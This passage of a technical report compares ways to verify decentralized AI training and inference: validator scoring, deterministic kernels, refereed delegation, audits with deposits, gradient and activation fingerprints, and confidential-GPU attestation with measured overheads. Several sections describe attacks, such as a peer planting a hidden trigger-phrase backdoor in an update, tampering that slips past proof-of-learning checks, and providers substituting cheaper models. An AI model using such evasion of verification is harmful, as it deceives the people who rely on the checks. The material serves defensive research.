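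Scoring takes little computation because it needs only forward passes. Testing an update before and after the trial step, on both assigned and random text, takes four forward passes. If each sample is 1 percent as large as the text the peer trained on, the four passes use about 1.3 percent as much computation as the peer's training. The validators in the earlier run evaluated five peers per round. At that rate, with about 24 peers, each validator's scoring would use about 0.3 percent of the network's total computation.

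Replication requires peers to follow exact instructions, but Gauntlet lets them train on more text than the minimum and rates them higher for it, because the extra training benefits the network. The overhead is harder to measure when peers can choose how much text to process. The 1.2-billion-parameter model scored about the same as a centrally trained one on three tests, but Lidin and colleagues could only estimate that its peers processed between 100 and 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the central run. The compute factor was therefore between about 0.8 and 1.7.

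The protection is also harder to measure. In simulations, Gauntlet gave a higher rating to a peer that processed twice as much text and a lower one to a peer that had fallen three rounds behind, but neither peer was trying to deceive the validator. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behavior may go undetected, and that a peer could do damage with a single bad update before its rating falls. To limit such damage, the earlier run scaled all updates to the same overall size. Covenant-72B scaled them relative to the median size, so that no peer could dominate the average.

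Scaling does not stop an update of normal size with a hidden purpose. An attacker could train on the assigned text and also teach the model to misbehave when it sees a rare phrase. The extra training would hardly change the loss on ordinary text, so the update could score well.

Gauntlet also relies on trust in the validators. Several of them score peers, and a blockchain protocol combines their scores to set rewards. In the 2025 design, however, the validator with the largest stake alone chose which updates entered the model. Lidin and colleagues did this for simplicity and say later versions could decentralize the choice. Until then, the 3f + 1 rule does not protect the choice of updates, since that validator could corrupt it if dishonest. A group of validators could agree on the updates with little added traffic, but each would have to score them independently.

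### The updates that Covenant-72B did not use

An average of 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round of Covenant-72B, and the network used 16.9 of them. If all active peers did the same amount of work, the network spent

24.4 ÷ 16.9 ≈ 1.44

times the computation that went into the model. The other 7.5 updates, or 31 percent, had no effect on it.

Much of this was spare capacity. With the limit of 20 updates per round, at least 4.4 of the 7.5 would have gone unused even if every update had passed the checks. Lidin and colleagues write in the Covenant-72B paper that they deliberately kept slightly more peers active than the network needed, so that others could quickly replace any that left. The limit of 20 accounts for a factor of at least 24.4 ÷ 20 = 1.22. Unfilled places, whether because updates failed the checks or too few peers were active in some rounds, account for a factor of at most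 20 ÷ 16.9 = 1.18.

It is unclear from the averages how many updates Gauntlet rejected as bad. If about 24 peers were active in every round, there were always enough to fill all 20 places, so the empty places suggest that Gauntlet rejected all of the roughly seven unused updates. If participation instead varied between very low and very high, the same number could have gone unused without any being rejected. Lidin and colleagues say that Gauntlet filtered out updates that seemed low-quality or copied, so it did reject some.

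The factor of 1.44 may overstate the wasted computation, because a peer that copies an update does almost no training. The factor may also understate the waste, because the count omits peers that trained but submitted nothing.

Raising the limit would have recovered some of the spare capacity. By Epoch AI's rule for the penalty of adding copies, going from 16.9 to 24.4 contributors makes each unit of computation about 7 percent less effective. If all the updates were good, the network would still have done about a third more useful computation per round, but every peer would have had to download more updates.

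The unused work does not necessarily raise the network's costs. In the 2025 design, all peers share one reward pool, so an extra peer reduces the others' shares without increasing the total. The factor of 1.44 therefore applies to computation and energy, and the owners of the unused machines bear much of the expense. They will keep paying it only while they expect their rewards to cover their costs, counting what they earn in rounds when the network uses their updates.

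## Checking work by repeating part of it

Replication repeats every task in full. A network can also catch dishonest peers with less computation by repeating a small random part of their work and comparing the results. A small difference doesn't prove that someone cheated, because two honest machines can run the same model on the same input and get slightly different numbers. The network can make all machines calculate in exactly the same order, which slows them down, or accept small differences, which means some cheating can go undetected.

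### Why honest results differ

Chips round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the order of additions changes on a busy server. A kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on a chip, divides its work to keep all parts of the chip busy. With one request, it may split a long sum in two and compute (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, there are enough whole sums to keep every part busy, so the kernel computes ((a + b) + c) + d. The answer to one user's question can therefore depend on how many other people are using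 the server. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main cause of varying answers. Different chips and software versions also change the order.

The differences are tiny, but text generation can amplify them. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which one token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 after 280 steps of generation. That reversed the ranking of two candidate tokens and changed the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model always chose its highest-scoring token.

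### The price of identical results

Thinking Machines published batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order no matter how many requests the chip is processing. These kernels are slower because they cannot adapt to the amount of work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version for SGLang, a program for serving language models.

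CoRun and BlockLock use the ordinary kernels but keep the batch shape constant. CoRun processes each prompt alone, then runs every generation step with the same number of requests, adding dummy requests if necessary. BlockLock processes prompts together but pads them to a fixed width.

All these methods assume that the checker uses the same type of chip as the provider. RepOps, from the decentralized computing company Gensyn, works across different types of chips. It lets a chip calculate many entries of a matrix at once, but makes it add up the terms of each entry in a fixed order (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, *Verde*, 2025).

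| Method | Test | Extra time | Same result on different chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' kernels | Inference, as cited by LMSYS | 61.5% | No |
| SGLang | Inference, Qwen3-8B, two fastest versions | 24–46%, average 34% | No |
| Batch-invariant vLLM | One generation step, Qwen3-235B | 356% | No |
| CoRun | One generation step, Qwen3-235B | 68% | No |
| BlockLock | Inference, compared with ordinary PyTorch batching | 0.5–0.8% | No |
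| RepOps | Inference, Llama-1B, A100 | 58% | Yes |
| RepOps | Training, Llama-1B, A100 | 67% | Yes |
| RepOps | Training, Llama-1B, T4 | 374% | Yes |
| RepOps | Fine-tuning, Llama-8B, A100 | 126% | Yes |

Batch-invariant kernels also slow down requests from customers who do not need identical results. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that adding a single request that needed identical results cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56 percent. CoRun is efficient only on a busy server. With one active request, it was slower than batch-invariant kernels once it padded the batch to more than 64. BlockLock has by far the best result in the table, but it guarantees the same answer only if the batch size and layout stay the same, so a checker would have to copy those too.

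Compared with normal training, the slowdown from RepOps could be many times larger than the table suggests. RepOps currently supports only 32-bit arithmetic, and Arun and colleagues compare it with ordinary 32-bit software, but developers usually train in 16 bits. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 19.5 trillion in standard 32-bit arithmetic. RepOps also guarantees identical results only for work on a single GPU, which rules out peers like those in Covenant-72B, who each split the model among eight GPUs.

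### Settling a dispute with a referee

Refereed delegation lets a client with very little computing power find out which of two providers is lying, as long as results are exactly reproducible. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed the method for ordinary computer programs, and Gensyn's Verde adapts it to machine learning.

1. The client gives two providers the same starting weights, data and settings. Both do the whole job, and each saves a checkpoint, a copy of the training state, every 400 steps.
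2. Each provider sends the referee, who may be the client, a fingerprint of its final result. If the fingerprints match, the client accepts the result.
3. If they differ, each provider sends the fingerprints of its 20 checkpoints. The referee looks for the first mismatch and finds that the providers agreed at step 3,200 but not at step 3,600.
4. Both providers repeat those 400 steps, this time recording a fingerprint every 20 steps. They then repeat the disputed 20 steps one at a time, and the referee finds that they first disagreed at step 3,417.
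5. For that step, each provider sends fingerprints of the inputs and outputs of every operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
6. If the providers disagree about what the operation was or where its inputs came from, the referee can settle this from the model's description and the earlier fingerprints. If they disagree only about the output, the referee recomputes that one operation and rejects the provider that got it wrong.

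The original method uses bisection, which halves the disputed stretch each round, so finding one step in 8,000 would take 13 rounds. Verde needs only three because fingerprints are small enough to send 20 at a time. Arun and colleagues estimate that recomputing a single operation takes the referee about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

Without a dispute, the overhead factor is at least 2 because both providers do the whole job. If RepOps adds 67 percent, the factor is 2 × 1.67 = 3.34. A dispute makes both providers repeat about 420 of the 8,000 steps, which raises the factor to about 3.5. Nearly all of the overhead comes from the duplicate run and RepOps, which are needed even if no dispute occurs.

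The checkpoints also take up space. Arun and colleagues estimate that 20 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model's weights take up a few hundred gigabytes. A provider also needs the optimizer's data to restart training from a checkpoint. This data is twice as large as the weights, so 20 full checkpoints would take up about 1.9 terabytes.

Verde protects the client if at least one provider is honest, while a majority vote requires most of them to be honest. If 20 percent of a large network is dishonest, the chance that two randomly chosen providers are both dishonest is 0.2², or 4 percent. The chance that most members of a five-provider voting committee are dishonest is higher, at 5.8 percent, and the committee takes two and a half times as much computation. If both of Verde's providers return the same false result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. Arun and colleagues warn that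 providers who use the same data center could also share a fault.

### Checking only when someone objects

With optimistic verification, a second provider does not have to repeat the whole job. The network accepts a result by default but gives others a limited time to challenge it. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for inference. The provider runs the model on a specified type of GPU with fixed software and a fixed random seed, then publishes an encrypted record of the request and answer and a signed receipt. If someone challenges the answer, a committee repeats the computation and checks whether every byte matches. The provider loses its deposit if the committee rejects its answer.

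In the system that Alves and colleagues describe, one honest checker is enough to detect fraud, but punishing it takes a committee vote. The system assumes that honest members hold at least two thirds of the committee's stake. In Verde, an honest referee can reject a false result without a vote.

Optimistic verification adds almost no overhead when nobody challenges results, but then it does not deter cheating. Checkers need a reason to keep looking even when they rarely find fraud, so a network can pay them to repeat randomly chosen pieces of work.

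### How large the deposit must be

Suppose that a provider gains *g* if it cheats and gets away with it. An audit catches it with probability *p*, in which case it gains nothing and loses a deposit *D*. The expected profit from cheating is

(1 − p) × g − p × D

Cheating does not pay if this is negative, which requires

D > g × (1 − p) ÷ p

If the checkers repeat 5 percent of the work and the provider has cheated on one piece, *p* is 0.05 and the deposit must exceed 19 times the gain. The table assumes that repeating a piece of work takes as much computation as doing it the first time.

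| Share of work audited | Minimum deposit | Extra computation, one checker | Extra computation, five checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 × g | 1% | 5% |
| 5% | 19 × g | 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 9 × g | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 4 × g | 20% | 100% |

Extra checkers repeat the same pieces of work, so that one dishonest checker cannot approve a false result or condemn an honest provider. They do not increase the share of the work that the network audits.

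If *g* is the price of the whole job, a provider has to lock up a deposit of 19 times that price. At 5 percent annual interest, locking it up for a month costs about 8 percent of the job's price.

Lazy providers are easier to deter than the formula suggests, because they have to cheat often to save much. Suppose a training run has 500 intervals and a provider skips the work in 50 of them. An audit of 5 percent of the intervals has about an 8 percent chance (0.95⁵⁰) of missing all 50. The provider is caught about 92 percent of the time, so a deposit of less than a tenth of the gain is enough to deter cheating.

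Sabotage is harder to deter because an attacker may need to tamper with only one interval to plant a hidden behavior, and that behavior can be worth much more than the computation costs. If it is worth $1 million to the attacker, a 5 percent audit requires a deposit of $19 million to deter the attack.

### Accepting small differences in training

Training audits that tolerate rounding differences let every machine use its normal, fast software. Hengrui Jia and colleagues published an early proposal of this kind, called proof-of-learning, in 2021. The trainer saves checkpoints and a record of which data it used at each step. A checker repeats some of the updates and accepts them if the resulting weights are close enough to the trainer's. To save work, the checker concentrates on the largest updates.

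Later research found serious weaknesses in this approach. A trainer can avoid being checked by keeping its false updates small. The checker also has to allow for rounding differences in honest work, and because these grow over longer intervals, it must accept larger differences from cheaters too. Congyu Fang and colleagues demonstrated practical attacks in their 2023 paper *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*.

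*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a trainer could secretly change particular predictions and still pass a distance check of this kind. With 2,000 steps between checkpoints, the attack succeeded every time for the language model Qwen3-4B and 11 percent of the time for BERT, an older language model. For the image classifier ResNet, it succeeded 60 percent of the time even with a checkpoint at every step. The paper proposes a rival method, and it tested only the comparison rule, not a full proof-of-learning system.

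Their own method, OVIG, compares gradients instead of weights. The model's owner first trains honestly for a short time on several types of GPU and measures how much the gradients differ. The provider then does the training and publishes a fingerprint of its checkpoints. Next, the network randomly chooses which intervals between checkpoints to audit. Each checker starts from the checkpoint at the beginning of a chosen interval and repeats the training up to the next checkpoint. It then calculates the gradient at its own endpoint and at the provider's, using the same data for both.

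The checker sorts the differences for individual parameters by size and compares them with limits at many points in the ranking, rather than reducing them to one number. This way, the checker catches a large change to a few parameters even when millions of others are unchanged. The limits are three times the largest differences seen in honest training.

OVIG caught every attempt to skip a tenth of each batch, reuse an old gradient, calculate at lower precision or alter the input data. Su and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew OVIG's limits and tampered as much as the limits allowed. The attacker tried to change 100 predictions that were especially easy to change. In Qwen3-4B, the attack changed 86 of them without a check, but none when it had to stay within the limits.

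OVIG can also reject honest work. When the researchers set the limits using one dataset and applied them to training on another, OVIG rejected 1.1 percent of the honest intervals. At that rate, an honest provider would fail an audit of 25 intervals 24 percent of the time. A 5 percent audit catches a provider who tampered with a single interval much less often than it would fail an honest one, so no deposit could make honesty the better choice. OVIG rejected no honest intervals in most of the other tests, so a network should set the limits separately for each kind of training.

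### OVIG's measured costs

Su and colleagues estimated the computation needed to audit a million steps of fine-tuning with five checkers. The table gives the total computation as a multiple of training without audits.

| Steps between checkpoints | 1% audited | 5% audited | 10% audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.21 | 16.47 | 26.80 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 1.29 | 1.53 |
| 500 | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.32 |
| 2,000 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 1.28 |

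Saving a checkpoint at every step adds a lot of computation and storage, even though the checkers repeat about the same number of training steps in every row. The provider has to fingerprint a million checkpoints, which alone takes about five times as much computation as the training, and the checkers have to load and authenticate thousands of them. Saving checkpoints less often avoids most of this work and reduces storage from 91 tebibytes to 46 gibibytes.

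With 2,000 steps between checkpoints, a 5 percent audit adds 14.3 percent, much less than the 25 percent in the simple calculation. The figures in the table imply that training without audits took about 32.6 hours. Five checkers each repeating 5 percent of it at the same speed would need 8.2 hours in total, but Su and colleagues report 4.6, which would mean repeating the work was almost twice as fast as doing it the first time.

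The cost estimates suggest a figure higher than 14.3 percent. Across different checkpoint intervals, the checkers' bill rises by $0.69 for each additional hour. At that rate, the $6.20 budgeted for this audit would pay for 9 hours, or 28 percent of the training time. If the bill covers only computing, 25 to 28 percent is a safer estimate.

The deposits fit the simple formula better. Su and colleagues calculate that the provider must deposit $493 for a 5 percent audit and $2,436 for a 1 percent audit. Both equal about $24 divided by the audited share, plus the checkers' bill. The $24 is close to the price of computing the whole run, so these deposits would deter a provider who wanted to save on computing but not one with more to gain from sabotage.

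Even at 28 percent, OVIG adds less overhead than exact comparison. If all machines used RepOps and one checker repeated 5 percent of the work, the overhead factor would be 1.67 × 1.05 = 1.75, because RepOps slows all the training, not only the audited part.

The experiment trained only 25 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters, with an optimizer that stores no extra data. A full checkpoint of Covenant-72B, with 32-bit weights and a typical optimizer's data, would take about 870 gigabytes, so 500 such checkpoints would take 436 terabytes. OVIG also does not cover attacks on the optimizer's data, and it relies on most checkers being honest.

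### Spot checks of inference

Checking inference takes less computation than checking training, because the checker already has the whole answer and can process it in a single pass, like a prompt. Karvonen and colleagues note that chips often process prompts three to five times as fast as they generate text. Checking every answer would therefore take 20 to 33 percent extra chip time, and checking 5 percent of them would take 1 to 1.7 percent.

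TOPLOC, developed at Prime Intellect, has the provider record a small fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) found that rounding affects large activations less than small ones, so the provider takes the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer every 32 tokens. It stores their values and positions in the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token. The checker recalculates the activations from the prompt and answer and accepts them if they are close enough to the recorded ones.

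Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC with different GPUs and software, and with providers that secretly changed the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. In these tests, it detected every change and never flagged an honest provider. INTELLECT-2 used TOPLOC to check the responses that contributors generated. Jaghouar and colleagues report that checking a response could be up to 100 times faster than generating it. The contributors did not know which of their responses the network would check, so they had a reason to generate all of them honestly.

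Karvonen and colleagues point out two weaknesses in TOPLOC. It uses the same limits for every model, and they found these too loose to catch some smaller changes, such as quantizing the weights. Its fingerprint also does not prove that the promised model wrote the answer. A provider can write the text with a cheaper model, run it once through the promised model to get the right activations, and pass the check. INTELLECT-2 therefore used separate checks on how contributors chose their tokens.

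Token-DiFR, the method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, checks the choice of tokens directly. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, by adding random noise to the score of each candidate and taking the highest total. If the provider and checker use the same random seed, they add the same noise and should almost always choose the same token. For every token in the answer, the checker calculates

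difference = highest total − total of the provider's token

Suppose the checker gets totals of 10.3 for "cat", 10.2 for "dog" and 6.0 for "car". It subtracts the total of the token the provider chose from the highest total. The difference is 0 if the provider chose "cat" and 0.1 if it chose "dog", which rounding could explain. If it chose "car", the difference is 4.3, which is very suspicious. The checker averages the differences over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

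With Token-DiFR, the provider has to record only the answer, so its overhead is zero. In tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. Using 300 tokens, a random sample from a model quantized to 4 bits looked more suspicious than one from the original model over 99.9 percent of the time. If a provider does not share its seeds, customers can still use the method today by asking for answers without random noise.

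Small deviations are harder to detect, especially if the checker has to allow for different types of GPU. For Qwen3-30B, a slight increase in randomness was hard to distinguish from the differences between honest providers using A100 and H200 chips. A provider could also change a few tokens where two candidates are almost tied. This gives it little control over the answer, but averaging over thousands of tokens would probably not expose the changes. Random checks will also usually miss a provider that cheats on only a few important answers.

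Karvonen and colleagues also developed Activation-DiFR, which records compressed activations. It needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization and sends 25 to 75 percent less data than earlier fingerprints. Like TOPLOC, it cannot check how the provider chose the tokens.

### Checking a path through the model

With TOPLOC and Token-DiFR, the checker has to run the whole model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for clients who cannot do this. The provider uses a Merkle tree to commit to every activation it calculated. The tree combines hashes, or short fingerprints, of the activations into a single hash, so the provider can later reveal individual values but cannot change them.

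The client then picks a number at random from the model's output and asks for the activations and weights that produced it. It repeats that calculation, picks one of the inputs at random, and checks how the model calculated that input. It continues back through the model, one value per layer, until it reaches the original question. Checking unconnected values would work less well, because a different model's calculations often differ noticeably only in the later layers.

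According to Anchuri and colleagues, producing this evidence takes milliseconds, while a full cryptographic proof takes minutes. They cite zkLLM, which proves every step of the calculation and needs around 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. The faster method gives a weaker guarantee. If a tenth of all paths contain an error, checking one path has a 10 percent chance of finding an error, and checking 20 independent paths has an 88 percent chance. If only one path in a million contains an error, the client will almost certainly miss it.

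Anchuri and colleagues show that the method detects when a provider substitutes a model that behaves substantially differently. In their experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the check also caught several attempts to invent activations that fit a false answer. They have not proved that every such attempt would fail, and a slightly altered model may behave too much like the original for the check to detect.

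The method also reveals some of the model's weights and activations to the client with every check, so a company that wants to keep its model secret could not let outsiders use the method without extra protection. Ordinary TOPLOC and Token-DiFR checks are even less suitable, because the checker needs all the weights.

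## Checking work with trusted hardware

Trusted hardware isolates a computation and signs a statement of the code it loaded, so a company can provide evidence of what it ran without revealing its weights. Nobody has to repeat the work, so there is no second result to compare and rounding differences do not matter. With well-tuned software, the slowdown is often only a few percent. However, customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a dishonest owner with physical access to the machine can defeat the protections of current chips.

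### How a confidential GPU works

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the H100, but it has published few technical details. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of the design from patents, open-source drivers and experiments. The GPU works with a CPU that has a similar feature, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP.

- The CPU runs the customer's software in a confidential virtual machine, a separate computer simulated on part of the physical one. It encrypts this virtual machine's memory with a key that the machine's operating system and administrators never receive.
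- The GPU blocks outside access to a protected region of its own memory. It does not encrypt the data there, so it can calculate at normal speed.
- Data on its way to the GPU has to cross a connection that the owner could tap. The virtual machine encrypts the data and places it in a shared area of memory, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. Results return the same way.

Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, also encrypt the connections between GPUs. The older H100 and H200 isolate a group of GPUs from the rest of the machine but leave the traffic between them unencrypted (Verma and Drean, 2026, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*).

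The signed statement is called an attestation. Every GPU contains a unique secret key from the factory, which it combines with fingerprints of its firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip) to create a signing key. It uses the signing key to sign a report containing 64 records of its firmware and settings. The customer's software checks that NVIDIA has certified the GPU and not revoked the certificate, and compares the records with NVIDIA's reference values. The CPU signs a similar statement about the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch. If both statements pass the customer's checks, the customer can send secrets, such as the key that decrypts the model's weights. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, attestation usually happens only once, at startup, so it does not delay individual answers.

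### What the signature proves

Valid statements from both chips show that genuine hardware in confidential mode started with firmware and software that match certain fingerprints. They do not show that the software does what the operator claims. If an operator promises to answer every question with a large model but runs a program that sends easy questions to a cheaper one, the attestation is still valid. To detect this, someone has to read the source code and confirm that it produces a program with the attested fingerprint.

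The GPU's report also doesn't identify the model that the GPU ran. To link an answer to particular weights, the attested program has to check the weights against a published commitment and sign the answer with a key that the CPU's statement covers. *PAL*M* (2026) proposes a system for attesting properties of models in addition to the standard report. For training, the program can show that it used a certain data file, but not that the file contains what the trainer claims.

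Attestation leaves other gaps. It describes the software at launch, so an attacker who later exploits a bug can change the program's behavior without changing the attestation. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) points out that on servers with several B300s, customers cannot yet verify the software and settings that control the switch connecting the GPUs.

A customer may not know which machine is answering. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can redirect a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The protocol checks the software's integrity, but confirming the server's location requires separate evidence.

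### Measured overhead of inference

Early studies of the H100, such as *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), found that confidential mode slowed language models by only a few percent on the GPU itself. But *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger slowdown when one H100 had to keep switching between models. Throughput was 45 to 70 percent higher with confidential mode off, mainly because each switch in confidential mode sent a model's weights over an encrypted connection.

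Later measurements cover newer chips and models split among several GPUs. The table shows normal throughput divided by throughput in confidential mode. The H100 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), and the B200 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Verma and Drean, whose company Tinfoil sells confidential inference, measured the B300 with the serving program vLLM, and NVIDIA measured it with a version of SGLang adapted to confidential mode.

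| Hardware and software | Model | Load | Input / output tokens | Overhead factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests per second | Not reported | 1.18 |
| 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests per second | Not reported | 1.21 |
| 1 B300, vLLM | Gemma 4 31B | 8 requests at once | 128 / 128 | 1.28 |
| 1 B300, vLLM | Gemma 4 31B | 8 at once | 8,192 / 512 | 1.12 |
| 8 B300s, vLLM | Kimi K2.6 | 1 at a time | Short prompts | 1.92 |
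| 8 B300s, vLLM | Kimi K2.6 | 32 at once | Long prompts | 1.43 |
| 8 B200s, adapted SGLang | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 at once | 1,024 / 256 | 1.17 |
| 8 B200s, adapted SGLang | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 at once | 1,024 / 2,048 | 1.03 |
| 4 B200s, adapted SGLang | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 at once | 1,024 / 2,048 | 1.02 |
| B300, adapted SGLang | Qwen3.5-397B | 4 to 256 at once | 1,024 / 1,024 | 1.02–1.08 |
| B300, adapted SGLang | Qwen3.5-397B | 4 to 256 at once | 8,192 / 1,024 | 1.01–1.04 |

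Software accounts for much of the variation in slowdown. With the standard version of SGLang, Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown factor of up to 1.64 for the small model Qwen3-8B on one B200. With their adapted version, a 72-billion-parameter model on the same type of chip usually slowed by about 1 percent or less. An operator who turns on confidential mode with ordinary software can therefore expect a much larger slowdown than NVIDIA reports. NVIDIA advertises 98 percent of normal performance, but the average in its table is about 96 percent.

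Percentages from different sources are not always comparable. Wang and colleagues report that throughput on the H100 drops by 17.7 and 21.1 percent, but they divide the difference by the lower throughput. As a share of normal throughput, the drops are 15.0 and 17.5 percent.

Confidential mode can also increase the energy used per token, even though a GPU draws less power while it waits. In Asad and Grunseid's slowest test of Qwen3-8B, power fell from 687 to 543 watts, but throughput fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second, so each token took 29 percent more GPU energy. They nevertheless write that confidential mode does not increase energy use, citing the lower power draw.

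### Why long computations lose less

Confidential mode slows communication but barely affects arithmetic. Yin and Wang found that a B300 GPU in this mode multiplied large matrices at 99.8 percent of its normal speed, while CPU-to-GPU transfers slowed from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second.

Generating text moves little data between the CPU and the GPU, but the CPU has to send many small commands, and each one takes longer in confidential mode. For a model on one GPU,

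overhead factor ≈ 1 + (commands per step × extra time per command) ÷ normal time per step

Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 microseconds of extra time per command. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model and eight requests, each step used about 185 commands and took 4.5 milliseconds without the extra time. The commands add 2.2 milliseconds, so the formula gives a slowdown factor of 1.49, and the measured factor was 1.50. If a larger model or batch took 30 milliseconds per step with the same number of commands, the factor would be 1.07.

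Software can reduce the number of commands by recording a whole sequence on the GPU and starting it with one command. In a simplified test with 181 commands per step, this cut the factor from 2.41 to 1.04. After each step, the GPU also returns the new tokens to the CPU, and in confidential mode this transfer can stop the CPU from preparing the next step. Adapted software avoids this delay by having a separate worker wait for the transfer.

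Larger models usually lose less because they do more arithmetic per step. On one H200, Verma and Drean measured a loss of 8 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1 percent for one with 70 billion. In the H100 results, Qwen3-30B-A3B lost more than the smaller Mistral-7B, but it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so it does less arithmetic per token. The two models also received requests at different rates, so the test does not isolate the effect of size.

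The penalty grows when a model runs on more GPUs, because they exchange results after every layer and each exchange takes longer. It is also larger for short answers, because GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while processing the prompt and that delay is spread over fewer tokens. Faster chips have a larger penalty too, since they finish the arithmetic sooner but take just as long to communicate. Yin and Wang found that the same software lost about 10 percent on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26 percent on the faster B300.

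Some techniques that speed up inference across scattered machines work poorly in confidential mode. DeServe and BloomBee save GPU memory by moving caches to the computer's main memory, but in confidential mode those caches would have to cross a slow encrypted connection. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, restoring caches this way increased the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Speculative decoding requires more communication between the CPU and the GPU, and Verma and Drean found that it raised the overhead on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26 percent to about 70 percent. Operators who combine these techniques with trusted hardware need to measure them together.

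### Measured overhead of training

Training involves more arithmetic per step than generating text, but it also requires the GPUs to exchange far more data. The table gives overhead factors for single machines with eight GPUs. Verma and Drean measured the H200 and B300, and Asad and Grunseid measured the B200.

| Hardware | Model | Training | Overhead factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B | All parameters | 1.22 |
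| 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B | Small set of added parameters (LoRA) | 1.48 |
| 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B | All parameters | 1.27 |
| 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B | Small set of added parameters (LoRA) | 1.42 |
| 8 B200s | 41B | All parameters, 16-bit | 1.13 |
| 8 B200s | 41B | All parameters, 8-bit | 1.24 |
| 8 B200s | 43B, mixture-of-experts | All parameters | 1.11 |

Methods that reduce arithmetic have higher overhead factors because communication takes up a larger share of each step. Asad and Grunseid's headline estimate of 10 to 13 percent leaves out their 8-bit result. For ordinary training on eight GPUs, a range of 1.1 to 1.3 fits the measurements better. This factor multiplies the network's other overheads.

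*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found much larger slowdowns. Training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2-XL. Combining gradients into fewer, larger messages reduced the GPT-2-XL figure to 3.03 times. Verma and Drean note that this study used emulated drivers, so the results are a poor guide to today's machines. The results do show how much encrypting many small messages can slow training.

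The overhead may be higher for clusters of several machines than the table suggests. In confidential mode, a GPU cannot send data directly to a GPU in another machine, so the data has to pass through both machines' CPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this overhead.

The detour matters much less for internet training, because peers rarely exchange data. In Covenant-72B, each peer sent and received about 40 gigabytes per round. At 10 gigabytes per second, moving this data between the CPU and the GPUs would take 4 seconds, compared with 20 minutes of computation. Most of the overhead would come from communication among the eight GPUs within each peer.

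Many volunteers could not use confidential mode. NVIDIA offers it on data-center chips and some professional cards, such as the RTX PRO 6000, but not on the consumer graphics cards that most contributors to Pluralis-8B used.

### Trust in the manufacturer and its firmware

The manufacturer certifies the chips, signs their firmware and publishes the reference values that customers use to check them. A manufacturer that certified a fake chip or signed malicious firmware could make a false attestation look genuine. Customers who use a confidential GPU have to trust two manufacturers, NVIDIA and the maker of the CPU.

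Most of NVIDIA's firmware is secret, so outsiders can inspect only part of what they are trusting. Gu and colleagues could not determine whether one of the main data paths between the CPU and the GPU was secure. On another path, they found that the H100 encrypted the content of control messages but exposed some accompanying information, which an attacker might be able to use to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

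Firmware also has ordinary bugs. In a February bulletin, AMD (2026) disclosed a flaw that could let a malicious operator see some of the data in a protected virtual machine. A genuine chip can run outdated firmware with known flaws, so customers need to check the firmware version as well as the signature.

### Physical access to the machine

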